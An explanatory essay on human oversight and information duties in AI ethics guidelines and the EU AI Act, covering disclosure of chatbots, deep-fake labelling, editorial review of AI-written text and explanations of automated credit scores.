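# Human oversight and information duties in AI ethics guidelines, and how they vary with context

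## The guidelines and what they ask

Ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) are documents in which expert groups, governments, international organisations or companies set out how people should build and use AI systems. Most have no legal force. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes both chatbots and programs that score loan applications.

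Two demands recur in these documents. The first is that people be told whether they are dealing with a machine, how it works and where it tends to fail. The second is that humans keep control, with somebody supervising the system who can correct it, overrule it or switch it off. Few people would object to either demand in the abstract, but it is harder to decide how much of each a given system needs. A music service that misjudges a listener's taste does little damage, while a program that advises on parole can help keep somebody in prison.

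On 8 April 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, one of Europe's central texts on human oversight and information duties. The guidelines apply to AI of every kind, and the group wrote that organisations would have to adapt them to each application.

### How the text came about

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked its 52 members to write ethics guidelines and recommend policies and investments. The group published its first version, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), for public consultation on 18 December 2018. The draft had five principles (do good, do no harm, preserve human autonomy, be just, be explicable) and ten requirements. It received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for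 trustworthy AI* (2019), the web page that accompanies the final text. The final text has four principles and seven requirements.

The final version has fewer requirements than the draft mostly because it merges some of them. The draft had separate requirements for respect for human autonomy and governance of AI autonomy, the latter followed by "human oversight" in brackets. The final version joins them as "human agency and oversight". It also combines robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, and non-discrimination with design for all. Transparency and accountability are unchanged, and only societal and environmental well-being has no counterpart among the draft's ten requirements.

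Putting autonomy and oversight under one heading slightly changed the meaning of oversight. In the draft, it was a way to govern the machine's autonomy. In the final text, it appears alongside the user's ability to make informed choices, which makes supervising the machine and protecting the person's freedom look like a single task. However, an official may supervise a benefits system closely and still leave the claimant with no say.

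The 2019 guidelines are voluntary and create no legal rights or obligations. They are not an official position of the Commission, and members of the expert group supported the overall framework without necessarily agreeing with every sentence. A company that ignores the guidelines may still break a law with similar requirements. The experts cite, for instance, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, which already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made entirely by a machine if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

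The guidelines have no legal force; the group instead offered a checklist that organisations use to assess themselves. Organisations tried out a first version between 26 June and 1 December 2019, and the group presented the final one in July 2020.

### From principles to duties

The guidelines start from the fundamental rights in EU and international law, from which the group derived four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means openness about what a system is for and how it reaches its decisions. The seven requirements translate the principles into things an organisation can do, and the checklist turns the requirements into questions. The group did not rank the principles or the requirements.

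Human oversight is based mainly on respect for human autonomy. The group argues that AI systems should not coerce, deceive or manipulate people without justification and should leave them meaningful room for choice, and it concludes that this means securing human oversight over the work processes in AI systems. Preventing harm is another reason for oversight, because a person who watches a system can also keep it from doing damage unrelated to anyone's autonomy. The group describes three forms of oversight (human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command), which differ in how often and at what level a person can step in.

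Whether other safeguards can replace human oversight depends partly on which of these reasons matters most. If oversight is meant to prevent harm, anything else that prevents the same harm could replace it. The group allows this kind of substitution, asking for more testing and stricter governance where there is less oversight. If the aim is to protect autonomy, the substitution seems harder to justify. Someone who loses a job through an automated decision may want a human to have made it, however well the software did in tests.

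The duty to inform comes mainly from explicability. The group asks for transparent processes, open communication about a system's purpose and capabilities, and decisions that can be explained, as far as possible, to the people they affect. It reasons that nobody can properly contest a decision without this information. The information is therefore also needed for fairness, which in the group's account has a procedural side. People must be able to challenge a decision and obtain redress, so they need to find out who is accountable for it and how it was made.

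The group turns these reasons into several tasks under the heading of transparency. Traceability means keeping records of data, methods and decisions so that somebody can reconstruct an outcome later. Explanation means giving an account of why the system produced a given output, suited to the recipient, since a layperson and a regulator need different accounts. Disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content. It applies even when there is no decision to contest, because the group objects to deception under both autonomy and fairness, and a chatbot that passes for a human deceives people even when the conversation is of little consequence.

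The experts promise less about explanation than about any of the other tasks. They concede that it is not always possible to tell why a model produced a particular output. For such "black box" systems, they ask instead for traceability, audits and openness about what the system can do. They add that the need for explicability depends heavily on the context and on how bad a wrong output would be.

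Oversight and information also depend on each other. A supervisor who does not know where a system tends to fail is unlikely to catch its failures, and an explanation is of limited use to someone who has been turned down if no human can change the decision.

### Who owes what to whom

The group distinguishes developers, deployers, end-users and the broader society. Developers research, design or build AI systems (EU law uses the term "provider" for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market). Deployers are public or private organisations that use a system in their own work or services. Two other roles matter for oversight and information duties. An affected person is someone about whom a system decides or advises, whether or not they use it. An overseer is the person an organisation assigns to supervise the system, and can intervene in what it does.

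Suppose a bank buys software to score loan applications. The software company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. The loan officer who can overrule a score is the overseer. The applicant is the affected person, and she may never learn that software was used unless the bank tells her.

According to the group, developers should build the requirements into the design, and deployers should make sure the systems they use meet them. End-users and the public should be told about the requirements and be able to insist that they are met. In practice, the deployer depends on the developer, because the bank can hardly explain a score if the software company has kept no record of how the model produces it.

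Overseers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. A loan officer who accepts every score without looking at the application is not really supervising the software.

### The same duties in international texts

Three international texts contain the same pair of duties, mostly in broader terms. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its Recommendation in May 2019, about six weeks after the European guidelines appeared. Its principles are usually called the OECD AI Principles, and ministers revised them in May 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert, the revision replaced the phrase "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", which is also the European group's heading. The new phrase is arguably weaker, because a person who oversees an outcome may only watch it rather than decide it.

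UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the older word "oversight". The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' education, science and culture agency, adopted it in November 2021. A UNESCO summary flyer lists "human oversight and determination" among ten principles.

The third text is a treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the organisation described "transparency and oversight requirements" that include identifying AI-generated content to users. A press summary, El Español's *La UE cambia las normas* (2026), adds that people should know when they are interacting with something non-human.

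| Text | Human oversight | Information | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Safeguards such as a capacity for human agency and oversight; means to override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm | Awareness of interacting with AI, including at work; plain information on data and logic where feasible and useful; enough for people to challenge an output that harms them | Not binding; a political commitment |
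| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | A principle of human oversight and determination | A principle of transparency and explainability | Voluntary for member states |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Oversight requirements | Transparency requirements, including identification of AI-generated content | Binding on its parties once in force |

The OECD text makes oversight, information and traceability depend on what is "appropriate to the context", but gives no method for deciding what is appropriate.

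The convention is the only one of the three with the form of law, and it had not taken effect by October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU. El Español reported that Spain had also ratified, but the database has no such entry. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and the EU is not a member. When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its own AI Act.

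### What the AI Act made binding

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, refers to the 2019 guidelines and still describes their principles as non-binding. The articles turn some of the guidelines' content into obligations. The Act bans a short list of practices outright and applies its strictest remaining duties, including human oversight, to high-risk systems. Disclosure duties apply more widely, to systems that converse with people or generate content. For most other systems, the guidelines remain voluntary.

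A system can count as high-risk because of its use or because of the product that contains it. The Act lists these uses, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. The bank's scoring software would fall under credit assessment. The product route covers AI that serves as a safety component in goods that EU product law already requires an outside body to assess, such as certain medical devices.

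Legislators had meant the duties for listed uses to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date an amending law came into force, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules, on the ground that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were running late, and left the general starting date alone. The timetable is now this:

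- 2 August 2026: the disclosure duties apply.
- 2 December 2026: providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk duties apply to listed uses.
- 2 August 2028: the high-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products.

The law firm Cobalt notes in *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) that the Commission has issued guidelines to help companies with disclosure, and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking. The Commission's AI Office supervises many of the systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and the amending regulation lets it fine companies that do not comply.

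Oversight comes later, as the European Union's AI Act will not require an overseer for the bank's scoring software before December 2027, and perhaps not then. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Further copies of the same model are also exempt. Systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private deployers have no such deadline. A bank that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and does not change its design could therefore run it for years without the Act's oversight duties. The applicant would have to rely on older law, such as the data protection rule on decisions that a machine makes alone.

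## Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Disclosure is the narrow duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI or with something AI has made. Under this duty, a bank with a chatbot on its website only has to tell customers that no human is writing the replies. Other duties cover explaining how the chatbot works, where it tends to fail and why the bank turned down a customer's loan application.

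In its 2019 guidelines, the expert group says that AI systems should not present themselves to users as human. It also says that people have a right to know they are interacting with an AI system, so the system has to be identifiable as one. Where fundamental rights require it, people should also be able to choose to deal with a human instead.

An organisation can meet one of these demands and fail another. A chat window headed "Support" that never claims to be human meets the demand not to pose as one, but many customers will still assume that a person is typing. The right to know requires the organisation to tell them before they ask. In a later passage of the same guidelines, however, the group loosened this demand by accepting that people may merely be "able to request and validate" that they are dealing with an AI system. That does not help customers who don't suspect it.

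Offering a human alternative goes beyond informing people. A claimant who can reach the benefits office only through a chatbot gains little from learning that it is a chatbot. The 2018 draft by the High-Level Expert Group on AI went further than the final text, giving everyone who uses an AI system a right to opt out and a right to withdraw. It also included a right to know about indirect interaction with AI, as when an employee passes on a program's suggestion. The final text omits both the general opt-out and the reference to indirect interaction.

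### The argument against hidden machines

The draft by the High-Level Expert Group on AI has a short passage on "covert AI systems", meaning machines that people may mistake for humans. The group warned that if people were not told they were dealing with an AI, those who control AI could "manipulate humans on an unprecedented scale". It counted androids, robots built to look as human as possible, among covert systems. Its members disagreed about how serious the concerns in this part of the draft were. The final version omits the warning about manipulation and the sentence on androids, but keeps the duty to tell people and a remark that confusing humans with machines can lead to attachment, influence or a lower value placed on being human.

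Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People behave differently towards a machine once they know that it is one.
2. Whoever runs a hidden machine can therefore steer people through their mistake, and can do it to a great many people at once.
3. People are entitled not to be steered in this way.
4. So machines that deal with people must be identifiable, and the organisations behind them must make sure that they are.

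There is good experimental evidence that people behave differently when they are told they are dealing with an AI. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who knew were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence was the same.

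Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues found something similar for cooperation in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Some played against a human and others against a bot, and the researchers either told them the truth about which it was or lied. Bots that passed as human got people to cooperate more than real humans did. This advantage disappeared once participants knew they were facing a bot, and it did not return as they saw the bot keep cooperating.

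Both experiments are from 2019, before most people had much experience of capable chatbots. Luo and colleagues found a smaller loss among customers who had used AI before, so the effect may well have shrunk since. But it would still matter unless it had shrunk a great deal.

The claim about manipulation is weaker. Concealing that a system is a machine does give its owner influence over people, and software can use that influence in a million conversations at once, which no team of human fraudsters could manage. But the influence is not always harmful. In the prisoner's dilemma, the people whom the researchers had deceived cooperated more, and mutual cooperation benefits both players. Disclosure also does not end manipulation. It corrects the false belief that the user is talking to a human, but a seller can still exploit many other false beliefs. Users of AI companions, chatbots designed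 to act as friends or partners, usually know that they are talking to software, and some become dependent on them anyway.

The argument for disclosure depends mainly on whether people are entitled to know that they are dealing with a machine. If the customers who hung up on the chatbot were simply prejudiced, it is unclear why the law should cater to them, since a call centre does not have to announce that an employee is foreign because some callers would rather not deal with foreigners. The best answer is probably that the presence of a person matters for reasons unrelated to competence. A human employee can give her word, feel ashamed of a lie or decide to make an exception, and callers may adjust what they confide and how patient they are accordingly. They can reasonably want to know whether they are talking to a person even if the machine would serve them better.

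This answer works well for conversations but is less convincing for written content, where the reader has no relationship with the author and mostly wants to know whether the text is true.

The experiments also show that a company can lose most of its telephone sales by disclosing that it uses a chatbot. This gives it a strong motive to keep quiet, and if it is honest while its rivals are not, it loses customers to them. A voluntary guideline is therefore unlikely to work well, whereas a rule that binds every seller at least removes the advantage of silence. Luo and colleagues also found that the loss was smaller when the chatbot identified itself later in the conversation, which gives companies a reason to delay disclosure, but EU law does not allow this.

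### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act contains its disclosure duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, are the main aid to interpreting them. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), the final version clarifies several points in the May 2026 draft and includes specific wording on AI agents.

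The European Commission at first approved only the content of the guidance. Its covering note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), explained that the guidance would not apply until it was formally adopted, which would happen once translations were ready. The guidance's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now offers 22 translations and describes the text as adopted. The guidance is still not binding, unlike Article 50, which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret authoritatively.

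| Subject of the duty | Who must act | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that interact directly with people | Provider | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | The AI is obvious; the law authorises the system for fighting crime, unless the public uses it to report crime |
| Systems that generate or alter audio, images, video or text | Provider | Mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input; authorised crime-fighting |
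| Systems that infer emotions or sort people by bodily data | Deployer | Tell the people exposed that the system is in operation | Permitted crime-fighting |
| Deep fakes, and published text on matters of public interest | Deployer | State that AI generated or altered the content | Authorised crime-fighting; a lighter form of notice for evident art or satire; human review plus editorial responsibility (text only) |

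For chatbots, the law puts the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI on the provider. If a bank buys a chatbot from a software company, the software company must build in the notice. The European Commission expects the notice to work for everyone who talks to the chatbot, whoever deploys it. If the bank develops the chatbot itself and runs it under its own name, the bank is the provider.

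The duty applies to direct interaction, which means a two-way exchange in which the system itself responds to the person. A single question and answer is enough, and the machine may start the exchange. The duty does not cover spam filters, recommendation systems or translation tools. Nor does it cover a program that suggests replies to a customer service employee, as long as the employee talks to the customer. According to the European Commission, a company cannot escape the duty by pointing out that a human could have stepped in. It must tell people that a reply comes from an AI unless a human has properly reviewed and sent it.

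Each person must learn that they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction with it, so a sales chatbot cannot wait until the customer has begun to like it. One prominent notice before the conversation is usually enough, but the European Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as when a system talks to children, gives financial or health advice, or acts as a companion. The system must also identify itself as an AI whenever somebody asks or seems confused about what it is.

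Providers can choose the form. A chatbot may open with a sentence about being AI, and a voice assistant may say so aloud. The European Commission is more specific about what fails when a provider relies on it alone:

- a line in the terms and conditions
- a watermark that only software can read
- the bare word "assistant"
- a general statement that the website uses AI
- a technical remark such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind most chatbots)

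A distinctive sound at the start of a call is not enough by itself to tell people they are dealing with an AI. But the Commission also wants notices to be proportionate, because people who see the same banner everywhere stop reading it.

A company that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the supervisory authority. Article 50 does not include the expert group's third demand, a right for people who learn they are talking to a machine to talk to a human instead.

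### When the AI is obvious

Under the Act, a provider need not tell people they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, a standard that comes from EU consumer law. The European Commission has the provider apply this standard by first working out who is likely to use the system, including people it did not have in mind, and then asking what an average member of that audience would notice.

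People need not be told that they are dealing with an AI when this is obvious, and systems for specialists meet that condition fairly easily. The Commission's examples are a coding assistant available only to professional developers, a diagnostic aid for trained health professionals and an internal assistant for staff who know that they are using AI. Computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game also meet it, provided that everyone can tell there is no other player. A helpdesk chatbot and a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal do not.

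The exception hardly applies to anything open to the general public. The European Commission wants to limit it to cases with "almost no doubt left", and does not accept that people recognise AI in a given conversation just because they know that AI exists. If the audience includes children, elderly people or people with little knowledge of AI, for whom the machine is less obvious, the provider cannot use the exception at all. This is a strict reading, since the law refers to a reasonably observant person, and a company could argue in court that the Commission has replaced the average user with the most vulnerable one. But the company would gain very little by winning, because a sentence at the top of a chat window would do it almost no harm if users already knew they were dealing with an AI, and if the sentence drove them away, the AI was not obvious.

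Unlike the other exceptions, the one for fighting crime allows deliberate deception. Police may use an AI system that poses as a person in an online investigation if the law authorises it and protects the rights of third parties. A police chatbot that takes reports from the public still has to identify itself as an AI.

### Marks for machines and labels for people

A fabricated video, unlike a conversation with a chatbot, can be shared widely, so people may see it without seeing a notice on the website where it first appeared. Article 50 therefore requires two kinds of marking. Providers of generative systems must put a mark in the output that software can detect, such as a watermark or hidden data in the file, and must make a means of detection available. Deployers must add a label that people can see or hear without any tool, but only to deep fakes and certain published texts.

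Under the Act, a deep fake is an AI-generated or altered image, recording or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" broadly, so a realistic but invented person can count, because viewers can be deceived about someone who might plausibly exist. On this reading, a synthetic video of a chief executive congratulating staff is a deep fake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. The maker need not have intended to deceive. Deployers must still disclose deep fakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

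Neither layer applies to every use of AI. Providers do not have to mark the results of standard editing, such as corrected grammar, reduced noise or a cropped photograph, and the Commission includes translations in this category. They must mark summaries, because a summary changes a text's content, and images whose meaning changes because AI has removed a person.

The largest gap concerns private individuals. Under the Act, someone who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer and so has no duty to label anything. The European Commission accepts that this exemption covers deep fakes that individuals spread on social media in a personal capacity. The provider's hidden mark should still be in the file, and other laws, such as defamation law, still apply. But viewers will see no label unless the platform or the maker chooses to add one.

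### Why an editor can stand in for a label

Deployers must label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission, these matters include politics, public health, the courts and consumer safety. It gives the example of an AI-generated newspaper summary of an article about a town council's decision. The requirement does not cover fantasy novels, ordinary product descriptions or a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user.

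The label is unnecessary if a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. According to the European Commission, the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance of the text, which includes at least checking the facts. Editorial control requires the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Correcting the spelling does not count, nor does having an editorial policy, running the text through a second AI system or giving it a quick approval. The publisher should also make the name and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find.

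Here oversight replaces disclosure, which makes sense if the label is meant to alert readers that an article may not have been checked. If a competent editor has checked a machine-written article about vaccines and takes responsibility for it, the reader is in much the same position as with an article by a junior reporter, whose drafts newspapers have never labelled.

An experiment supports this reasoning. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered participants' ratings of its accuracy and their willingness to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a human or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". Altay and Gilardi traced it to the belief that AI had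 written the labelled headlines entirely on its own, with no human supervision. If readers generally take the label that way, putting it on a carefully checked article would mislead them about how the article was produced, even though the label is accurate.

The exception does not extend to deep fakes, because an editor can make a text as reliable as any other by verifying each claim in it, but cannot make a fabricated photograph of a riot genuine by checking it.

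Substituting editorial review for an AI label has two weaknesses. Review protects readers' interest in accuracy, but readers who care about authorship for its own sake, perhaps because they pay for a columnist's own thoughts, will not find out that AI was used. The substitution also depends on the review being real, which readers cannot check, because an article that an editor has checked line by line looks the same as one that a publisher has illegally failed to label. Through automation bias, a tired editor with forty AI drafts to approve may stop checking them properly without noticing, and so publish unlabelled articles that legally need a label.

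### A human voice filtered by AI

The 2018 draft by the High-Level Expert Group on AI gave one example of a borderline case, a human speaking through an AI voice filter. The 2019 guidelines repeated the example, but neither document offered a solution.

If the worry is that people will mistake a machine for a human, there is nothing to disclose, because the caller is right to believe that she is talking to a person. Article 50 leads to the same result for conversation, because the software only carries the exchange and does not take part in it.

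The filter may still deceive her about which person is speaking. A program that removes background noise changes nothing she cares about, and the European Commission treats it as standard editing. The Commission also exempts synthetic voices that let people with disabilities communicate. At the other extreme, a fundraiser who uses AI to sound like a famous actor is producing a deep fake and has to disclose it.

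A call centre that uses a voice filter to give all its employees the same regional accent is a harder case that falls between these. The resulting voice is realistic but not quite the employee's own, so it could fall under the Commission's broad reading of "existing" persons. It could also pass as a cosmetic adjustment. The sensible test is probably whether the customer relies on what the filter changes. Someone ordering shoes hardly relies on the accent, but if a bank's customers trust an employee because he sounds local, the bank should tell them about the filter.

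The reverse arrangement, in which an employee reads out word for word what an AI system writes for him, may be more troubling. Article 50 requires no notice in this case, because the interaction with the system is indirect. The expert group's draft included a right to know about indirect interaction, which would have covered this case, but the group later dropped it.

### An agent that emails a stranger

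An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that change things outside it. Suppose a woman asks her agent to find a second-hand piano, and it writes to a man who is selling one. He has never agreed to deal with AI, and he may spend an evening writing answers that no human will read.

The European Commission says the seller must be told that he is dealing with an AI. This duty falls on the agent's provider. Because the provider cannot know in advance whom the agent will contact, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to deal with a person, for instance with a label at the top of the email. The woman, as a private user, has no duty of her own. If she reads the agent's draft properly and sends it herself, the message is hers and needs no label. If the seller also has an agent and the two agents settle the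 matter, there is no one to inform until a message reaches a person.

The Commission also wants the agent to disclose on whose behalf it is acting. This seems to go beyond Article 50, which only requires that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. There is a good reason for this, since people who don't know whom an agent represents have nobody to hold to the bargain. But a human buyer's agent can often keep a client's name confidential, and a well-known collector may have honest reasons for wanting the same from an AI agent. A narrower rule might serve both sides by requiring the agent to say at once that it is an AI acting for someone, and to name that person before any commitment is made.

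### An article drafted by AI and lightly edited

A local newspaper has an AI system draft a report on a planning decision. An editor changes six words and publishes it. Whether the report needs a label depends on what the editor did before making those changes.

The amount of editing is a poor guide to whether an AI-drafted news report needs a label, although most people would look at it first. An editor has reviewed the draft if she compared it with the council's minutes, confirmed the figures and was free to reject it. If the newspaper also takes editorial responsibility, it can publish the report without a label, even if she changed nothing. The report needs a label if she only tidied the grammar, or if she rewrote every sentence for style without checking the claims.

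If the newspaper has an AI system shorten the report after the editor has approved it, and the system changes the substance, the European Commission considers the exception void. The editor would then have to read the report again. A newsroom that automatically adapts each story for its app, newsletter and social media accounts could lose the exception for each version.

The newspaper will also need a way to show that the check took place. The file's history shows that six words were changed, but there is no record of an hour spent reading the council's minutes unless somebody makes one.

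## Explaining how a system works and where it fails

A note that an editor spent an hour checking an article against the council's minutes is a small example of traceability. The expert group's 2019 guidelines list traceability under transparency, along with three tasks that are easy to confuse with it: explaining a particular output, being open about why the organisation uses the system, and telling people how well it works. An organisation can do any one of these without doing the others.

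For a bank that buys software to score loan applications, traceability means documenting the data behind the model, how people collected and labelled it, which algorithms the developer used and what the system decided in each case. If the software rejects self-employed applicants for no good reason, someone can search the records for the cause. The applicants may never see these records.

An explanation of an output covers one application and its score. The group wants people to be able to demand such an explanation whenever a system significantly affects their lives. The explanation should also come in time to be useful.

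The group also wants the bank to explain how far the software shapes its decisions, the reasons for the software's design, and why the bank uses it. An applicant may care more about this than about the mathematics. Calling the branch might help if loan officers treat the score as one consideration among several, but it probably won't if the bank bought the software to process small loans without staff.

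Statements about accuracy and limits describe the system in general. A bank may truthfully report that its software predicts defaults correctly nine times in ten without knowing why the software gave a particular applicant a low score. It may also give a clear reason for every refusal even though its software is wrong half the time.

### One refused loan, three explanations

Suppose a woman applies for a loan of €12,000. The software gives her 571 points, below the bank's cut-off of 600. Her €9,000 of credit card debt and two missed payments on a phone contract counted most against her. A loan officer looks at the score and confirms the refusal. The applicant, the loan officer and a regulator all have some claim to an explanation, but they face different decisions.

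| Recipient | Decision they face | What the explanation should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Whether to contest the refusal, correct an error or apply again later | The data about her that the software used; the weight of the debt and the missed payments; the fact that she would have passed with less than €5,000 of debt; the loan officer's part in the decision; how to object |
| Loan officer (the overseer) | Whether to overrule the score | The same factors; how often the software wrongly rejects people just below the cut-off; what it cannot take into account, such as a better-paid job that starts next month |
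| Regulator | Whether the system is lawful and works as the bank claims | The origin of the training data; the version of the model in use that day; error rates for different groups; logs of scores and of how often officers overruled them |

The most useful part of the explanation the applicant receives may well be the list of data. If it includes a missed payment that belongs to another customer with the same name, she can prove the error without understanding anything about the model.

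The sentence about €5,000 of debt is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have changed the result. She can use it to decide what to do before she applies again. It is less useful for contesting the refusal, because it doesn't show whether the model should treat €9,000 of debt as a reason to refuse a loan. Several such explanations are usually true. She might also have passed with a higher income, a smaller loan or a different postcode, so a bank that doesn't want to discuss postcodes can mention the debt instead.

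To overrule the score, the loan officer needs to know when to doubt it, and the applicant's letter lacks this information. A list of reasons for the score mostly gives her grounds to agree with it.

A regulator will rarely care about a single loan, but it has the time and staff to look for patterns. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into things an assessor can check. One is whether the system records its actions and decisions in logs that reveal any tampering. Another is calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and its actual performance. Of the applicants to whom the software gives a 20% risk of default, about 20% should default. The applicant could do little with this information, and her letter would be of almost no use to the regulator. The pilot version of the expert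 group's own checklist obscures this difference by asking for an explanation that "all users can understand".

### From shopping recommendations to parole

The group says the need for explanation depends on the context and on the harm a wrong output would do. For example, inaccurate shopping recommendations may raise little ethical concern, unlike a system that evaluates whether a convicted offender should be released on parole. An organisation has to judge where its own system falls between these two. A refused loan needs much more explanation than a shopping recommendation, and a refused mortgage presumably needs more than a refused store card.

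Measuring the need for explanation by the harm of a wrong output overlooks people affected by correct ones. A prisoner denied parole because of a correct prediction still seems entitled to reasons. He cannot know that the prediction is correct until he has seen them, and even if he accepts it, he may argue that it should not decide his case. On this view, the need for an explanation grows with the importance of the decision, even if the system rarely errs. The group's own account of fairness supports this view, since it gives people a right to contest decisions in general, not only mistaken ones.

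### When nobody can explain the output

For "black box" systems, the group falls back on traceability, audits and honest statements about capability, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. Since the group wants explanations so that people can contest decisions, these measures should be judged by whether they let people do so.

Records let a loan applicant find and correct a wrong entry. An audit may show that the software rejects women more often than men with the same repayment history, which would support a complaint on behalf of many applicants. Published error rates help everyone judge how much weight to give a score.

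But suppose the audit finds that 6% of the refusals are mistakes. Neither the applicant nor the bank can show whether her refusal is one of them. If she says she is a good risk, the bank can only reply that its software is usually right, which doesn't give her a reason she could dispute.

A better remedy is for somebody to decide the case again without seeing the score. For example, a loan officer reads the file, makes her own decision and gives reasons that the applicant can dispute. The software remains as opaque as before, but the applicant gets the reasons they needed, which the bank will stand behind. Similarly, a judge gives the parties a reasoned judgment that they can appeal, without having to describe what went on in her brain.

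This remedy uses the staff time that the bank bought the software to save, and an officer who has seen the score may simply look for reasons to support it. Still, without a fresh decision of this kind, the group's fallback helps auditors much more than it helps the people the bank turned down.

### The ten-euro phone contract

EU data protection law goes further than the guidelines here. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a company must tell someone about an automated credit score. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month on the basis of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that specialises in such assessments.

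The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had arrived at its result. The company replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it cited a trade secret as its reason for saying no more. The information it did provide suggested that her credit standing was very good, so the refusal made even less sense to her. An Austrian court found that the company had breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The enforcement authority then decided that the company had already done enough. The customer went to court again, and the judges in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR phrase requires.

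An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the customer should receive the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data led to the same value. The expert thought the company should also give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check whether it had told her the truth.

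According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation like the one about €5,000 of debt.

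The word "actually" means that a plausible account of how credit scores generally work is not enough. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the favourable result it had shown the customer differed from the unfavourable one behind the refusal.

The Court added that a company must explain the computation, however complex it is. This is stricter than the 2019 guidelines, which let an organisation rely on records and audits when it cannot explain an output. It seems to follow that a company that cannot explain a model should not let that model make such decisions alone.

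A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets, as an Austrian provision did. Disclosure to the court partly answers the expert's worry about checking the explanation, because a judge can compare it with the real method even when the customer cannot.

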